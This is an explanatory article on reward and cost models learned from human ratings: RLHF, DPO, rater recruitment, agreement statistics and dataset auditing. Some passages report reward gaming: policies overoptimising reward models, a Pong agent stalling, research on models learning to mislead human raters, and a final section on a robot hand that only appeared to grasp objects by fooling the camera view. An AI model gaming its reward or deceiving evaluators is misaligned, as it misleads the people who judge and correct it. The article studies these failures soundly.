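# Reward and cost models learned from human ratings, and how well they capture human values

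## What a learned reward or cost model is and what it is used for

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score meant to track how good people would judge the response to be. A cost model has the same form, but its score measures harm, so lower is better. Developers fit both to human judgements and use them where asking a person every time would be too slow or expensive, mainly in training the language models behind chat assistants.

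Some goals don't need such a network, because a program can check whether a chess game ended in mate or whether a list is in order. Other goals are hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The formula for success would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person. Most people can still recognise a well-scrambled egg. Learned rewards are useful for goals like this, where people can recognise a good result more easily than they can specify it.

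Text has the same difficulty. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a Reddit post by a 20-year-old man about to go on his first real date. He and the girl will cycle to the beach, he is nervous, and he wants tips. One language model summarised the post as a question about what to bring and do on a beach date with a girl he met a few days ago. Another wrote that he is going on his first ever date, cycling to the beach, nervous and excited, and would like tips. ROUGE, the traditional formula for grading summaries, counts the words that a candidate shares with a summary written by a person. Each candidate shares eleven of the twenty-one words in the poster's own summary, so a plain word count scores them equally. The poster's summary is also a little misleading, since it describes a first date after three years in a relationship. Across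 many such comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE's ranking matched human judgements about 57% of the time on summaries from ordinary models, and about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from their best ones.

A reward model is trained on examples instead of being written as a formula. A rater reads both summaries and marks the better one. The two summaries and the label form a preference pair. Training on thousands of these pairs adjusts the network until it usually scores the preferred response higher. Suppose it gives the second summary 1.2 and the first 0.4. The Bradley-Terry model, the standard formula for converting a difference in scores into a probability, turns this gap of 0.8 into a 69% chance that a rater would choose the second. Only the gap matters, because adding ten to every score would not change the predictions.

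Developers start with a base model, a language model already trained on text, and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. Because the model already has knowledge of language, training on the ratings only has to teach it what people like.

The policy is the system that the scores train or steer, usually another language model. Intended values are what the people the system serves, or its developers, want it to do, as distinct from what raters marked as better. In the beach example, the researchers wanted a summary that faithfully conveys the post to someone who cannot read it, but a hurried rater might pick the longer text. A cost model would add little here because neither summary harms anyone. It matters when the most helpful answer to a request is also dangerous.

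### The RLHF pipeline and its objective

Reward models are mainly used for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a policy learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3, a large language model that could continue a text but often ignored instructions. The team hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps.

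1. Contractors wrote model answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of four yields six preference pairs and a ranking of nine yields thirty-six. The researchers fitted a reward model to these pairs.
3. On 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels at all, the policy wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy so that high-scoring responses became more likely.

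Developers can repeat the last two steps, collecting new comparisons on the outputs of the latest policy.

The quantity that the final step maximises is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response drawn from the policy $\pi$, $r$ the reward model's score, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those it started with, and the number $\beta$ sets how heavily the penalty weighs. In practice the training code subtracts $\beta\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ from each response's score, so a response that the policy has made much likelier than before must earn its place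 with a higher score.

Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, where that model's scores are most reliable.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the known solution to this problem, in which the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A small $\beta$ can therefore make the policy almost certain to write the higher-scoring response, even when the difference in score is modest and may be an error. For the two summaries with scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the odds of the policy writing the higher-scoring one rise by a factor of 2.7 when $\beta$ is 0.8, and by a factor of almost 3,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

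The penalty does not preserve all of the policy's earlier skills. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained policy scored worse on public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Raising $\beta$ lowered the reward and never fully restored the scores. They reversed most of the declines by adding a third term, which rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text from its original training.

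### Other uses of the scores

A reward model can also improve outputs without changing the policy. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user sees only the top one. The method is simple, but it takes roughly N times as much computation per answer. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies it to agents that have caused harm while operating a computer. A language model proposes several plans for repairing the damage, and a reward model fitted to people's choices between such plans picks the highest-scoring one. The alternative was to give a language model a list of criteria, but the model would then have had to estimate how people weigh one criterion against another, information that the preference pairs contain.

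The same selection can produce training data. In rejection sampling, developers generate many responses, keep those with the best scores, and train the policy to imitate them. *Lecture 2* of researcher Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book course presents this as the simplest complete way to get from a pretrained model to one tuned on preferences.

Developers also use reward model scores to evaluate models. Ouyang and colleagues used them to decide which version of their imitation-trained model to keep. The model's prediction error on held-out text, the usual measure, got worse after one pass through the data, but further passes raised both the reward model's score and the ratings people gave. Two of the researchers also spent an hour each looking for the best introductory text to put before GPT-3's prompts, and the team chose the text with the higher reward model score. An error in the reward model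 does a different kind of harm when scores are used for evaluation, because it misleads developers about which system is better.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can train a policy on preferences without a separate reward network. The solution given above gives the best policy for any reward function, and it can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of that policy. The reward of a response equals $\beta\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the probability that a rater prefers one of them can be written in terms of the policy alone. Training can then fit the policy directly to the preference pairs, without reinforcement learning. This method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). The reward is now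 implicit and can be recovered, up to the prompt-only term, by comparing the trained policy with the one it started from. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats DPO as the origin of a class of methods that update the policy directly from preference data. Developers still use it. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes a model for text, images and video whose reinforcement learning begins with a stage that includes DPO. The labels came from checking whether answers were correct, which shows that DPO needs preference pairs but not necessarily human raters.

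### Origins

Learning from human comparisons was an established idea by 2017, but earlier systems handled only small problems. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled it up to deep neural networks. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and said which they preferred. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well on eight standard tasks as robots trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were mixed even with 5,500 comparisons, and in Qbert the agent never got past the first level. More tellingly, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which no reward function existed, from 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

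Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summarization, a language task that people judge by taste, and collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries. Raters preferred summaries from the smaller of the models trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries. The models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, which explained part of their advantage, but most of it remained after correcting for length.

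Ouyang and colleagues then moved from a single task to the varied prompts that OpenAI's customers wrote. Raters preferred the answers of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. About 57% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, so the standard tests of the time, built around questions with fixed answers, were a poor measure of how useful such a model was.

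### Learned rewards and automatic checks in 2026

Since then, developers have come to rely considerably less on reward models. Where a program can check the answer, they now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, distinguishes preference tuning, which teaches taste using a learned judge, from training on verifiable rewards, which come from a program such as a unit test or an exact-match check. Code is the clearest case. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the training system compiles each C++ solution to a programming problem, runs it against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise. *GLM-5* (2026) describes more than 10,000 environments built from real software issues in nine programming languages, all with tests that determine whether a change works. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) extends rule-based checks to logic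 problems and to instructions when a program can confirm they were followed.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that even when an answer can be verified, the result does not determine what to reward or by how much, because developers may also care about style, consistency or length.

Developers still use learned rewards for tasks whose outcomes a program cannot check. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) was trained in two stages on tasks with checkable outcomes, then in a separate RLHF stage to improve instruction following and overall interaction quality. Training for its successor, Nemotron 3.5, merged the two kinds, and either a verifier or a reward model scored each response, depending on the task. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) makes the same division for a model that handles images, using strict correctness where a true answer exists and learned preference models for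 open-ended writing. Models that reason at length before answering gained the most from verifiable rewards, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the online edition of Lambert's textbook, notes that they still use large amounts of RLHF.

The form of learned reward models is changing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its developers dropped reward models that output only a number. For tasks that are hard to verify, they use a generative reward model, a language model that writes an assessment before giving its verdict, guided by a rubric, or written list of criteria. The policy itself serves as this reward model, and it needs only a small set of human annotations. GLM-5's developers kept number-only reward models as one of three signals, alongside rules and generative models. They report that number-only models are efficient and give steady scores but are easier for a policy to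 exploit, while generative models are harder to exploit but give noisier scores. Automatic checks have displaced learned rewards in code, mathematics and logic, but training for advice, conversation and most writing still relies on rewards fitted at least partly to human judgement.

### Three questions about fidelity

How well such a target captures human values depends on three separate matters, and success in one does not guarantee success in the others.

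Developers can measure how well a model predicts its raters' choices by testing it on comparisons kept out of training. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of raters whose comparisons they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6% of the time. The raters agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, so there was little room to do better.

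Ratings may not express what users want. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their raters were not the users who had written the prompts, and that the result mostly reflected the preferences of the raters and the researchers who instructed them. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, their model replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed the many factors involved. The researchers suspected that this was because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. If so, a reward model that predicted those raters' judgments perfectly would also have rewarded the evasive answer.

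A reward model's scores can become unreliable once a policy is trained to raise them. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Stiennon and colleagues optimised policies more and more strongly against one reward model. The summaries improved at first, then got worse, until higher scores went with summaries that people liked less, an effect known as overoptimisation. Accuracy on held-out comparisons gives little warning of this, because most of those comparisons come from policies that had not yet been optimised so strongly.

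## Collecting the ratings

Before training a reward model, developers determine much of what it can learn by choosing the prompts, the systems that answer them, the people who judge the answers, and the question those people are asked. Most of these choices have reasonable alternatives, and published datasets differ widely.

### Prompts and responses

Prompts from real users show what people ask for, but they depend on who those users are. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers who were trying early versions of their InstructGPT models in a web interface, and accepted at most 200 from any one account. OpenAI's early customers came from a waiting list that began with the company's own employees, and more than 96% of the data was in English. Customers seldom wrote instructions to the original GPT-3, so contractors wrote the first prompts, basing some of them on uses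 that people had described when applying for access. Contractors' prompts can fill a gap like this, but they depend on guesses about what users will ask.

Developers can also rebalance the prompts that users send. For *HelpSteer2*, one of NVIDIA's openly licensed datasets, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) took over 95% of their prompts from a site where people share ChatGPT conversations. They sorted the prompts into about 1,000 topics, sampled evenly across them, and gave the most complex prompts double weight. They removed coding and non-English prompts because their raters could not judge them.

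When developers leave out certain kinds of prompt, the reward model has to score responses to them without any human judgements of similar responses to learn from. For a later dataset in the series, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), raters were told to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice and requests for unsafe content. One example of a prompt to skip asks what to do when feeling depressed or suicidal. The rule protects raters and the company, but it removes questions on which a bad answer could do great harm.

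The responses should come mainly from the policy that the developers are about to train, because the reward model will need to detect that policy's typical mistakes, which differ from those of other models. In his textbook chapter *Preference Data*, Lambert calls such data "on-policy", a term he uses loosely for responses from the current family of models. He cites research that found on-policy data particularly important for RLHF, but concedes that the need for it is not well documented. Ouyang and colleagues collected most of their comparisons on responses from imitation-trained models, and some on responses from models already trained with reinforcement learning.

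On-policy pairs are harder to judge, because two responses from one model tend to resemble each other. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries themselves, they agreed with one another about 80% of the time if one summary came from an imitation-trained model and the other from a person. They agreed only about 65% of the time if both were highly random samples from one policy trained by reinforcement learning. On-policy comparisons are the most relevant, but their labels therefore tend to be the noisiest. A public dataset also cannot be on-policy for everyone who uses it. HelpSteer3-Preference used 17 models and always paired responses from two different ones, so its responses are varied but don't match any particular policy.

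### Raters

Ouyang and colleagues recruited about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They kept the team small to stay in close contact with it, and answered questions in a shared chat room. Candidates first took a screening test that asked them to flag sensitive text, rank responses and write answers to delicate prompts. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own, looking for roughly 75% agreement, and graded the written answers, looking for roughly 6 out of 7. Because they could not legally hire by demographic group, they also asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive text.

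Nineteen contractors answered an anonymous survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. The screening favoured people who already judged as the researchers did. That helps a developer who wants labels to follow a specification, but it makes the ratings weaker evidence of what anyone else wants. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of what developers disclose about their data, reports no further information of this kind from OpenAI for GPT-4 or follow-up work.

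Generalists struggle to rate responses that take specialist knowledge to check. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science and mathematics, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency in the language for responses in 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part. The groups also differed in geography. The United States supplied 57% of the general raters but 25% of the code raters, while India and Egypt together supplied 35% of the code raters and under 3% of the general raters.

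Ordinary users know what they meant by a prompt, which neither hired group can know. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) recruited people to compare two answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, only one of which drew on stored facts about them. A stranger could hardly judge whether such a personal detail was welcome. But users are less able to check facts outside their own knowledge, and many products collect only a thumbs up or down from them.

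### The question and the scale

Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to infer what the writer of the prompt intended, while the users in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* said which answer they would prefer to receive. The wording of a question also affects how much raters must guess. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked whether a response was potentially harmful, but raters had to speculate about how someone would use the text. The researchers therefore replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether a response contained violence or denigrated a protected group. Raters can answer these from the text alone, though together the questions cover less than most people mean by harm.

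Raters can record the same judgement in several formats. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025) reproduces worked examples from its rating guidelines. In one example, the prompt asks for a list of four ways to increase oxygen emission, marked with lower-case letters starting from D. Response 1 lists trees, algae, green spaces and indoor plants, marked d to g. Response 2 uses capital letters and recommends exercise, on the mistaken grounds that faster respiration releases oxygen. In the table below, the graded preference and the written reason follow the guidelines, and the numerical scores are illustrative.

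| Format | What the rater records | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Response 1 | Which response is better | The size of the gap, the reason, and whether either response is good |
| Graded preference | Response 1 is much better | The direction and size of the gap | The reason, and whether either response is good |
| Absolute score (1 to 5) | 5 and 2 | The quality of each response, on a scale that applies across prompts | Small differences between responses with equal scores |
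| Score per attribute (1 to 5) | Helpfulness 5 and 2, correctness 5 and 2, coherence 5 and 3, complexity 2 and 2, verbosity 3 and 3 | The respects in which the responses differ | Small differences, and the particular faults behind a low score |
| Written justification | Response 2 has the wrong letter case and false claims about respiration | The reason, in a form that others can check | A number that training can use directly |

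According to Lambert, most developers train on comparisons and keep absolute scores as supplementary data. Comparisons can show small differences that scores miss. The HelpSteer2-Preference raters gave both scores and preferences, and in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, the combined preference still favoured one response. But a comparison doesn't show whether the preferred response is good. A choice between two wrong answers looks the same as a choice between two right ones, so Wang and colleagues also let raters say that neither response was valid.

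The strength of a preference is also informative. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites earlier work in which graded comparisons, which record this strength, outperformed plain ones. Lambert notes that developers have often collected the strength but trained only on which option was preferred. Each format's effect on the finished reward model depends on training.

Designers of a graded scale must decide whether to allow ties. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues forced a choice so that raters would look harder at small differences, but some raters wrote in their justifications that the two responses were equal. The raters' preferences averaged about zero in 22% of the pairs, and the team left these pairs out of training. Forcing a choice had probably turned some ties into disagreements. The users in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could answer "about the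 same" and did so in 148 of the 821 judgements that the researchers kept.

Separate scores for each attribute can show why a rater preferred one response to another. If a rater picks the longer of two answers, the choice alone does not show whether they preferred its length or its content. In HelpSteer2, raters scored every response on the five attributes in the table so that a reward model could learn to distinguish verbosity from quality. Correctness added little information beyond helpfulness, because the two scores had a correlation of 0.94.

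Raters can also compare more than two responses at once. This yields more pairs per prompt, as in the InstructGPT rankings, but takes more effort from the rater. To reduce this mental load, Wang and colleagues cut the number of responses per prompt from four in the original HelpSteer to two in HelpSteer2. A better interface may also help. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten expert users spent equal time giving feedback with a pairwise tool and a groupwise tool. The groupwise tool led to the better policy in seven of the ten sessions, which is encouraging, though the study was small.

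### Written guidelines

Good qualities can conflict, so guidelines tell raters which to prioritize. For the labels that trained InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. They had put off the hard decisions about when a model should refuse a request. For the final evaluation they reversed the order, because truthfulness and harmlessness were what they "really care about". The raters therefore judged the finished system by different priorities from those the reward model had learned.

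The rating guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference ranked following instructions first, correctness second and formatting third. If two responses were otherwise equal, raters were to prefer the shorter one. A reward model trained on these ratings will learn that preference for brevity, even though it came from the guidelines rather than the raters. HelpSteer3-Preference let raters search the internet to check claims but did not let them use language models, because the ratings might then have come from a model instead of a person.

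Detailed guidelines make labels more consistent, partly by replacing the raters' views with those of whoever wrote the guidelines. Loose guidelines let raters apply their own views, but each rater may then understand "helpful" differently. Outsiders can seldom tell which has happened because, as Lambert notes in his course lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, labs normally keep their labelling instructions private. OpenAI released the InstructGPT instructions in 2022 and later deleted them, and Lambert now hosts a copy.

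### Cost and volume

Lambert estimates that a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000. A typical contract runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones, while both sides work out what they want. Buyers must book raters for mathematics or code weeks ahead. A team whose training is running late cannot easily postpone the ratings, and may pay for ratings of a model it has little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on ratings that were never used in a final model.

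Small studies cost far less. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid users $14 an hour for a task of about 30 minutes. For the 87 people whose ratings were kept, that is roughly 75 cents per usable judgement, before platform fees. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI set pay by project, skill and local living costs, while Translated, the vendor for the multilingual part, paid at least the local minimum wage.

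Commercial datasets are much larger than open ones. Wang and colleagues note that Meta disclosed having more than a million comparisons for Llama 2, whereas HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476. Lambert considers the HelpSteer series the largest recent set of human preference data to be released. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have published all their human preference data and how they collected it.

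A fixed budget can pay for one label each on many responses or several labels each on fewer. *HelpSteer* (2023) used one rater for each of its 37,000 responses, while HelpSteer2 used an average of 3.4 raters for each of its 21,362. The same base model scored 66.1% on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, after training on HelpSteer and 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2. The improvement can't be attributed to the extra raters alone, because the HelpSteer2 responses also came from stronger and more varied models.

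### How far raters agree

The simplest measure of agreement is how often two raters choose the same response. Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed 72.6% of the time, with a margin of 1.5 points. A second group, which supplied no training data and took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The screening therefore did not produce higher agreement, unless the second group had easier comparisons.

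Agreement of 73% implies that single labels are quite noisy. If every comparison were equally hard, each rater would choose the more popular response about 84% of the time, because $0.84^2+0.16^2\approx0.73$, and about one label in six would go against the majority. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons have only one label, to save money. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

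For graded scores, researchers often use quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of cases where one rater gives score $i$ and another gives $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance if the two scored independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. A gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calculated kappa for MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and for HelpSteer2 with the high-disagreement samples put back. The percentages and kappas in the table are not comparable with each other.

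| Source and data | Design | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | Hired raters, training comparisons | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | Screened contractors | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | Unscreened contractors | 77.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Four raters per pair | κ = 0.268 |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | High-disagreement samples included | κ = 0.389 |
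| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 helpfulness | First round, then final data | κ = 0.465, then 0.791 |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | Before and after filtering | κ = 0.489, then 0.878 |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference | After filtering | κ = 0.890 |

The high figures at the bottom are due in large part to filtering. For HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five people rated each pair, and the team kept the three labels closest to one another. Suppose five raters give 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3, where positive numbers favour the second response. The team keeps 2, 2 and 1, so the dataset records a clear preference for the second response, although two of the five raters clearly preferred the first. This procedure would raise kappa even if people answered at random. In HelpSteer2, some of the improvement came from clearer guidelines and the removal of unreliable raters, but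 the team and its vendor also discarded about half of all annotations. A kappa of 0.89 therefore measures agreement among the labels that were kept, and is weak evidence of how far people agree on such questions.

### What disagreement can mean

Discarding conflicting labels makes sense if the raters were careless. If the prompt was ambiguous, it is better to rewrite the question, and if people want different things, both labels are correct. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes of disagreement into the data, the task and the raters, and separates systematic from random variation, because a model can learn only the systematic kind.

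Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in pairs whose raters had favoured different responses, leaving out those where every preference was slight. Such pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They read samples of these pairs and often assigned several causes to one pair. Differences in length played a part in 38% of the sampled MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones, and ambiguous prompts in about a fifth of both. One prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. One response described itself as a server and the other displayed the program's command line, and both are reasonable readings of the prompt. Errors in the responses played a part in only 14% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones.

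They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than rater error. The evidence is suggestive, but the researchers agreed only moderately with one another about the causes, with unweighted kappas just under 0.6. Reading the responses also cannot show whether a rater was paying attention, because when one response is much longer, a random click looks like a preference about length.

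Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, ask whether raters had a preference in the first place. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Raters may also unknowingly answer different questions, if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Random noise would mostly cancel out, so these raters seem to have leaned in one direction. But removing them could also remove the views of a group whose members answer less consistently, perhaps because they are working in a second language.

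Asking the same person twice separates some of these cases. Ten of the users in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged 75 pairs again after three days and favoured the same response 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when their first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight, though ten people are too few to establish that difference. People who change their own minds this often will also disagree with one another, even if they share the same values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the test misses consistent differences in interpretation, since someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass it.

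Comparing agreement on different questions put to the same raters can also help explain why they disagree. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts rated emotional support from language models on three attributes. On the 60 cases with two expert ratings, kappa was 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the user and 0.40 for how far it endorsed the user's view, though the second figure is very uncertain. Carelessness would probably have lowered agreement on both attributes, so it is more likely that endorsement is harder to define or recognise.

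All these checks need each rater's labels. The public versions of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 originally contained only combined labels, and Zhang and colleagues needed the dataset creators' help to release the individual ones.

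## Checking whether the ratings express what people want

Raters can agree with one another and all be wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities. $R^*$ is what developers want to raise, such as whether an answer is correct. $R^{\text{human}}$ is the rating that a person with limited time gives. $R^{\text{train}}$ is the reward used in training, usually a reward model's prediction of those ratings. More labels and a larger network bring $R^{\text{train}}$ closer to $R^{\text{human}}$, but they don't narrow the gap between $R^{\text{human}}$ and $R^*$.

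A reward model that predicts raters perfectly also reproduces their errors, and selecting answers by its scores can make those errors more frequent. Suppose 60% of raters choose a fluent wrong answer over a clumsy right one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model that fits these choices exactly scores the wrong answer higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$. Best-of-N selection between the two would return the wrong answer every time, although 40% of raters chose the right one. Random rating errors do less harm because they shrink the difference in scores without reversing it.

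### Describing a dataset before training on it

Nobody can read tens of thousands of response pairs, and a reward model trained on them predicts which response raters will choose without explaining why. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to summarise what raters preferred in such a dataset without deciding in advance what to look for.

1. An embedding model converts each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one list from the other gives a representation of how the two responses differ.
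2. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that must rebuild its input from a few active features, learns 32 features from these differences. On average, only four are active for any one pair. The sign of a feature shows which response has more of it.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words, such as "uses emojis". Another language model applies that description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if these judgements correlate significantly with its values.
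4. A logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to the raters' choices.

The regression is

$$\Pr(y=1)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell)$$

where $y=1$ means that the rater preferred the first response, $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\sigma$ is the function that turns any number into a probability. A positive $\beta_j$ means that responses with the feature tend to win against responses of the same length without it.

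The first three steps need no ratings, so developers can run them before paying for any. They show which preferences a dataset could measure. If both responses in every pair take a secular view, the ratings can't show whether people prefer a religious one. Raters for PRISM and Community Alignment, two of the datasets that Movva and colleagues examined, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in tone and in whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment's responses came from one model, which was asked for four answers with diverse values, and they differ more in content.

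The other five datasets were LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena), where visitors to a public website choose between two chatbots' answers; Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which contains crowdworkers' choices; votes on Reddit comments; PKU-SafeRLHF; and the preference data for Tulu 3, an open language model. The researchers removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, because embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is right.

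A reward model trained on the same pairs provides a benchmark for how much the features explain. Across five of the datasets, the features achieved on average 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance. The share was 93% on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF. A developer can therefore learn most of what drives votes on LMArena from a short list of features. On HH-RLHF, the features leave most of the predictable signal unexplained, and that part could include an undesirable pattern.

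The strongest preference on LMArena was against refusals. A response that refused had a predicted win rate 31 percentage points lower than one that did not. In the pairs that showed this difference most strongly, one response had correctly refused a toxic request and the other had often complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe one. HH-RLHF's raters, by contrast, tended to reject responses that went along with violent or illegal requests. A developer who mixes the two datasets, as is common, would be training on contradictory labels.

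Movva and colleagues then swapped the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs where this feature was strongest. They trained a small reward model on the original data and again on the relabeled data, and tested both versions on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark on which random guessing scores 25%. Accuracy on the safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no significant loss elsewhere. The gain shows how much harm a small, identifiable part of a dataset can do. The same change moved 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 points in LMArena's public ranking.

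A feature's description can mislead if nobody reads the examples behind it. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, although 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that the raters objected to mentions of sustainability where it was irrelevant, rather than to sustainability itself. A reward model could still learn to give lower scores to all responses that emphasise sustainability, including those where it is relevant.

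An earlier method uses only prompting. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) show a language model one labelled pair at a time and ask for principles that would explain the choice. Their program groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests how well each reproduces the labels, and keeps the best as a "constitution" for the dataset. The method can work with little data. From 65 pairs whose labels the researchers had deliberately reversed, it produced principles that let GPT-4o match 66% of the reversed labels on new pairs, compared with 27% without the principles. On real datasets it found a preference for numbered lists and, more weakly, for overly long answers.

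Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, taking each method's top ten features per dataset. Of the 50 features from their own method, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI, which also missed LMArena voters' dislike of refusals. The principles from Inverse Constitutional AI tend to be broader, so the two methods can complement each other.

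Both methods find correlations, so neither can show that a rater chose a response because of a given feature. This matters less to a developer than to a psychologist, because a reward model can learn a correlation whether or not the feature influenced the raters. A more serious limitation is that a summary of what raters chose doesn't show whether they were mistaken, since checking that requires some independent way of knowing the right answer.

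### Judging by appearance

In one early experiment, the researchers could see that the ratings had rewarded the wrong behaviour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a companion to the paper by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot hand trained to grasp objects using people's choices between video clips. The policy instead learned to hold the hand in the camera's line of sight, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the raters saw the scene from a single viewpoint. Their labels were reasonable judgements of what they saw. More raters watching from the same angle would have agreed, so neither majority votes nor agreement statistics would have exposed the problem. The researchers fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

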